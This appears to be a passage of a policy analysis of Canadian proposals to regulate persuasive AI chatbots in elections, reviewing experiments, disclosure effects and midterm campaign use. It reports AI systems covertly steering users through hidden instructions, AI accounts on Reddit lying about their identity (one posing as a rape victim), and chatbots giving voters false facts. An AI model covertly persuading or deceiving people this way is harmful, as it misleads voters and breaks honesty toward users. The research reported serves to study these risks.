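A chatbot could display its sponsor's name and still mislead voters. Bill C-25 creates an offense of knowingly making false or misleading statements, intending to affect or disrupt an election, about matters such as who can vote, where and when to vote, and the results. The offense does not cover a chatbot that invents an opponent's position on health care, or an operator whose chatbot gives the wrong voting date by mistake.

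Lin compares the problem with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information its website chatbot gave a customer. The customer's loss had a dollar value, but Lin argues that the harm from political misinformation is too diffuse to measure this way, which leaves "a practical accountability vacuum."

None of the five recommendations fills that gap. A record of the chatbot's instructions could expose a campaign that had told it to lie. But chatbots told to use facts still make some inaccurate claims, and an investigator would find nothing wrong with their instructions.

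Vargiu and Nai argue that regulation should extend to how companies train and optimize the models. They expect future campaign rules to include transparency about the goals of post-training, when developers adjust a model's behavior after its initial training. They also mention limits on political outreach and AI disclosure, which the proposals in Lin's brief would provide.

The *Science* study supports their concern about optimization, since picking the most persuasive draft replies reduced accuracy somewhat. Nobody could learn of this selection from the instructions alone. Lin's proposed record could cover it if sponsors also had to state whether anyone had trained the model, or selected its replies, for persuasion. Regulating model training in general would require much broader legislation, which Tenove and his co-authors consider unlikely in Canada for now.

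### Whether a sponsor notice would weaken persuasion

Voters might discount a chatbot's arguments once they know who is behind it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran the closest test in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the consensus view among economists over three rounds of messages with each participant.

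The researchers randomly assigned some participants to first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party. A stronger version added facts about OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's political ties and a photo of him with a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, and a control group read nothing.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 points after the stronger one. The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4 percent of those in the control group reversed their view completely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the stronger warning.

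Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, according to an AI comparison of the transcripts. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion significantly more than the general one did. This suggests that naming the sponsor would matter more than telling users they are talking to an AI, a label that made little difference in the working papers cited in the *Nature* paper.

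If a sponsor notice had the same effect as the stronger warning, a 10-point shift like the one in Canada would shrink to about 7 points. The real figure could be lower, because a notice reading "Paid for by the Conservative Party" shows the chatbot's allegiance more plainly than a remark about training data. It could also be higher, because users might ignore a short line at the edge of the screen, while these participants read a full paragraph before they started. The study also concerned economic misconceptions, not candidates, and used a single model in a single conversation.

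Disclosure also has the drawback of making good arguments less persuasive along with bad ones. ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful in this experiment, and the warnings made people less willing to accept its corrections. A sponsor notice would similarly make some voters more skeptical of a party's chatbot even when it was right. This is a reasonable tradeoff for knowing who is speaking.

### Assistants with no political sponsor

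Lin's rules would apply only when someone deploys a chatbot for partisan persuasion, but many voters will get political advice from ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rather than from a party's chatbot. Erikson reports that before the May 2026 local elections in the United Kingdom, one in seven voters said they were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5 percent had already done so.

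These assistants can still steer voters. Before the 2025 Dutch parliamentary election, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of 15 parties far too often. Tenove told the committee that the think tank Demos tested several AI services during the Scottish parliamentary election and found factual errors in 34 percent of the responses, including wrong dates and invented candidates. A notice naming the sponsor would not fix either problem because these assistants have no sponsor.

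Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks this goes too far. Existing tools that match voters to parties mostly attract people who are already educated and interested in politics, but a chatbot can answer almost any question at the user's own level. Erikson would keep the advice available but require companies to write policies on elections and voting advice, disclose how political ads were targeted, and submit to independent audits.

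Audits suit this problem better than Lin's disclosure rules, because an auditor can ask an assistant the same questions many times and check whether it favors a party. But Erikson acknowledges that Canada has no independent agency suited to the work, and suggests that universities or civil society groups could do it in the meantime if they had funding and access to data.

Lin's proposal covers general-purpose assistants when someone pays to place political ads in them. OpenAI has begun running ads in ChatGPT in some markets. If it accepted political ads in Canada, a party's payment for one would count as a placement cost under the existing definition, because it would buy access to an audience. The ad would need a tagline during an election, but ChatGPT's own advice on how to vote would not.

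## How far the results carry over to real campaigns

Lin's case for new rules assumes that chatbots can sway voters in real campaigns, not only in experiments. To win votes this way, a campaign would have to reach voters, get them to talk to a chatbot, hold their attention against rival messages, and change whom they intended to vote for. The change would also have to last until they voted. The *Nature* experiments measured the change in intention directly but left out most of the other steps.

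| Step | What the *Nature* experiments measured |
|---|---|
| Reaching voters | Nothing; the researchers recruited people from survey panels |
| Getting them to talk | Nothing; participants had already agreed to take part in a study |
| Competing with rival messages | Nothing during the conversation; some indication from the U.S. follow-up |
| Changing their intention | The change in all three countries |
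| Lasting until the vote | The share of the U.S. effect left after 41 days on average, before election day |
| Casting the vote | Nothing |

About a third of the shift remained at the U.S. follow-up, after participants had spent the intervening weeks in the middle of a presidential campaign. This is some evidence that part of the effect can last despite rival messages. But an opposing campaign would try to rebut the chatbot while it was making its case, and nobody did that in the experiment.

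### People who agree to talk

In the peer review file, Referee 1 pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than those who would not. In a real campaign, distraction, cynicism or reluctance could weaken the effect. Vargiu and Nai added that people often meet persuasive AI by choice, that many messages compete for their attention, and that they can ignore sources they dislike. Daniel Gayo Avello told Science Media Centre Spain that the participants had selected themselves, that they knew they were in an experiment, and that the researchers had not measured actual votes.

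Lin and his co-authors accepted most of this. They added to the paper that getting voters to engage with a chatbot would be "a major challenge," particularly for the other side's supporters, who had moved the most. They also acknowledged that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may be easier to persuade than others. But they told the same referee that such models "could have a meaningful influence on election outcomes" if deployed at large scale. For that to happen, a campaign would first have to get voters to engage with the chatbot.

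Self-selection would not necessarily exaggerate the effect. The effects were larger among people who trusted AI and smaller among the politically involved. A campaign chatbot would probably attract both groups, since people who trust AI are more willing to talk to a bot and people interested in politics are more willing to discuss an election. The effects also remained significant among people with little trust in AI. The more serious problem for a campaign is that few people might talk to its chatbot.

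### From conversations to votes

Suppose 1,000 opposed voters complete a conversation with a campaign's chatbot. If 1 in 13 switch, as with the pro-Poilievre chatbot in Canada, the campaign gains about 77 supporters. If a third of those switches last until election day, about 26 remain.

This estimate combines a switching rate from Canada, where the researchers did not measure persistence, with a persistence figure from the United States, where fewer people switched. The U.S. figure also measures the average shift in points, not individual switchers.

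Reach affects the result much more than either of these uncertainties. The next table applies the same assumptions to a campaign that contacts 100,000 opposed voters. The lowest response rate, 1.7 percent, is the share of targeted voters who answered one campaign's chatbot in the 2026 U.S. midterms. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes this figure to CBS News.

| Share who complete a conversation | Conversations | Voters who switch | Switches left on election day |
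|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100,000 | 7,692 | 2,564 |
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 769 | 256 |
| 1.7 percent | 1,700 | 131 | 44 |

Even the last row is generous. It assumes that everyone who replies finishes the conversation, and that opponents reply as often as other voters.

These numbers make Pennycook's scenario of flipping an election district by district look difficult. Overcoming the 1,000-vote lead in the earlier example would take about 6,500 completed conversations if every switch lasted. At a response rate of 1.7 percent, the campaign would have to contact about 380,000 of its opponent's supporters, several times the population of a typical Canadian electoral district. If only a third of the switches lasted, it would have to contact more than 1.1 million. A campaign could limit the fading by talking to voters in the last few days before the election, but it would still need a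 much better response rate or a much closer race. With a lead of 100 votes and no fading, about 38,000 contacts would be enough.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In comments to Science Media Centre Spain, Walter Quattrociocchi, unlike the other critics, said the measured effects were probably conservative, because people's everyday exposure to AI is continuous and cumulative. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a version of this idea in a field experiment.

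The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. These participants used a custom-built, ChatGPT-like assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. They paid participants in every group to hold at least ten conversations a week.

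The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of UBI. It was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the discussion already touched on a subject such as jobs, money or taxes. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. In the final survey, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

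Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit that measures change relative to how much people's answers vary. The single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot proposal for payments of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' preregistered statistical test, but the one-point change on the ballot proposal was not significant. Seven weekly surveys also showed no detectable effect and no clear sign of growth over time, which counts against Quattrociocchi's expectation.

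One reason was that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up UBI. After five weeks, the subject had come up in conversation for only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the subject.

The message also had little effect on those who did receive it. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved them by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the overt effect. The third of participants whose habits gave the assistant the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but moved no further. The researchers suggest that a brief aside is much weaker than a sustained argument. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about UBI in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

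The assistant could persuade people when they discussed the right subject. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with an assistant instructed to present it favorably. Views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk" of AI. Such experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has started, but people seldom start one on their own. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of U.S. conversations with Claude, and people asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent. Lin and co-authors had already described people's willingness to sustain political discussions outside a survey as "a critical bottleneck" in their *Science* study.

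A company that tried harder to persuade users would also be easier to catch. Even with this restrained approach, the stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

Only 0.7 percent of conversations on the researchers' own platform during the eight weeks concerned the midterms, but that came to 1,501 conversations, or about one for every two participants. Ordinary users would probably have fewer such conversations, since they aren't paid to chat. Velez and colleagues caution that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

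This study is a good test of what would happen if an AI company secretly steered its users, but a poor test of the campaign chatbots in Lin's brief. The participants were not choosing between candidates, and the researchers expect covert persuasion to have even smaller effects in a prominent election. More importantly, a campaign does not have to wait for someone to mention taxes. It can text voters and make its case openly, which is the approach that worked in the study.

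The overt result strengthens the *Nature* findings because these participants came from voter rolls, not survey panels. However, they had still agreed to join a paid study, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people emailed had enrolled. How long the overt effect lasted is unknown because the researchers dropped a planned second follow-up after seeing how small the stealth effect was.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

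Once a voter is willing to talk, a chatbot may do better than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, from June 2026, describes four experiments in which AI models and human experts tried to persuade people by text. In conversations about British policy issues, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and nearly 6 points further than professional canvassers. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

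In the last experiment, which measured behavior, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organization Forethought, objects that the donations were fractions of a pound. That is fair, because someone who gives away a few pence will not necessarily abandon a party they have supported for years. Still, the result is some evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in a survey.

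The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it.

That limit matters for campaigns because few voters want to read 294-word text messages, so a texting bot might perform more like the restricted AI. Even then, a campaign would have the equivalent of a coached champion debater who could hold thousands of conversations at once.

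The experiment also left out getting a stranger to stop and listen, which is another part of a canvasser's job. The researchers supplied the listeners for both sides, and the canvassers had to work by text instead of face to face. The results show that AI is better at arguing with someone who has already agreed to talk, but they don't show whether it would win more votes than a canvasser in the same neighborhood.

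### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have begun to try AI conversations with real voters. Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that campaigns were using bots taught to sound like the candidate. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of midterm campaigns used AI for text conversations. One of them was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI."

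These campaigns give the chatbot approved material and instructions for dealing with voters. It can then hold thousands of conversations a day and record what people care about. Lin studied the use of chatbots to change people's minds, and only some of these campaigns also use them for that.

Tadepalli reports that in the campaign with the 1.7 percent response rate, between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted. An hour is much longer than the conversations in the *Nature* experiments, although people may have left long gaps between texts. This campaign seems to have had more trouble getting a first reply than keeping some of the people who replied talking.

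None of these figures measures whether anyone's vote changed. A campaign could test this by randomly choosing which voters to text and later surveying both those it didn't text and those it did, including people who never replied. Counting only people who finished a conversation would bring back the self-selection problem that Referee 1 described.

Tadepalli looked for evidence in the election results instead. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages were changing minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

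This is weak evidence about chatbots, because people can't have a conversation with an AI-generated ad. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and they would already reflect any persuasion that happened before the pollsters called. An effect of 44 votes per 100,000 people contacted, as in the example above, would be far too small to show up in polls.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns reach real audiences. This evidence, too, is mainly about spreading content rather than one-on-one conversations. The midterm results and the failed influence operations are a reasonable argument that AI persuasion has not already transformed elections, but they cannot rule out small effects in close races.

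### The price of attention

Tadepalli's explanation for the gap is more convincing than the polling evidence. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention and read long messages from a source they tend to trust, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion." Outside an experiment, a campaign has to get people's attention first.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Simon calls persuasion the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one, citing an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

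The saving is real but modest for a technology that can produce replies for almost nothing. At those prices per persuaded voter, 5,000 U.S. dollars, somewhat more than a third party may spend in one Canadian district, would persuade only about 70 to 100 voters. This suggests that spending limits could restrain campaign chatbots more than the cost of the conversations alone would imply.

AI has persuaded people outside the laboratory in at least one case. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of users. They also lied about who they were, in one case by posing as a rape victim.

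Nobody had paid these readers or told them they were in a study, so the result addresses some of the critics' doubts about artificial settings. But the readers had asked for opposing arguments, which few voters do when a campaign texts them. Linch gives more weight to the limited impact of AI persuasion elsewhere, and rates AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional.

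Some voters do start conversations with chatbots about the election. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots sometimes recommended candidates. Reaching these voters is no longer an obstacle, but the company behind the chatbot controls the answer, not the campaign. Velez and colleagues found that hidden asides about a policy had little effect, but they did not test a biased answer to someone who had directly asked how to vote.
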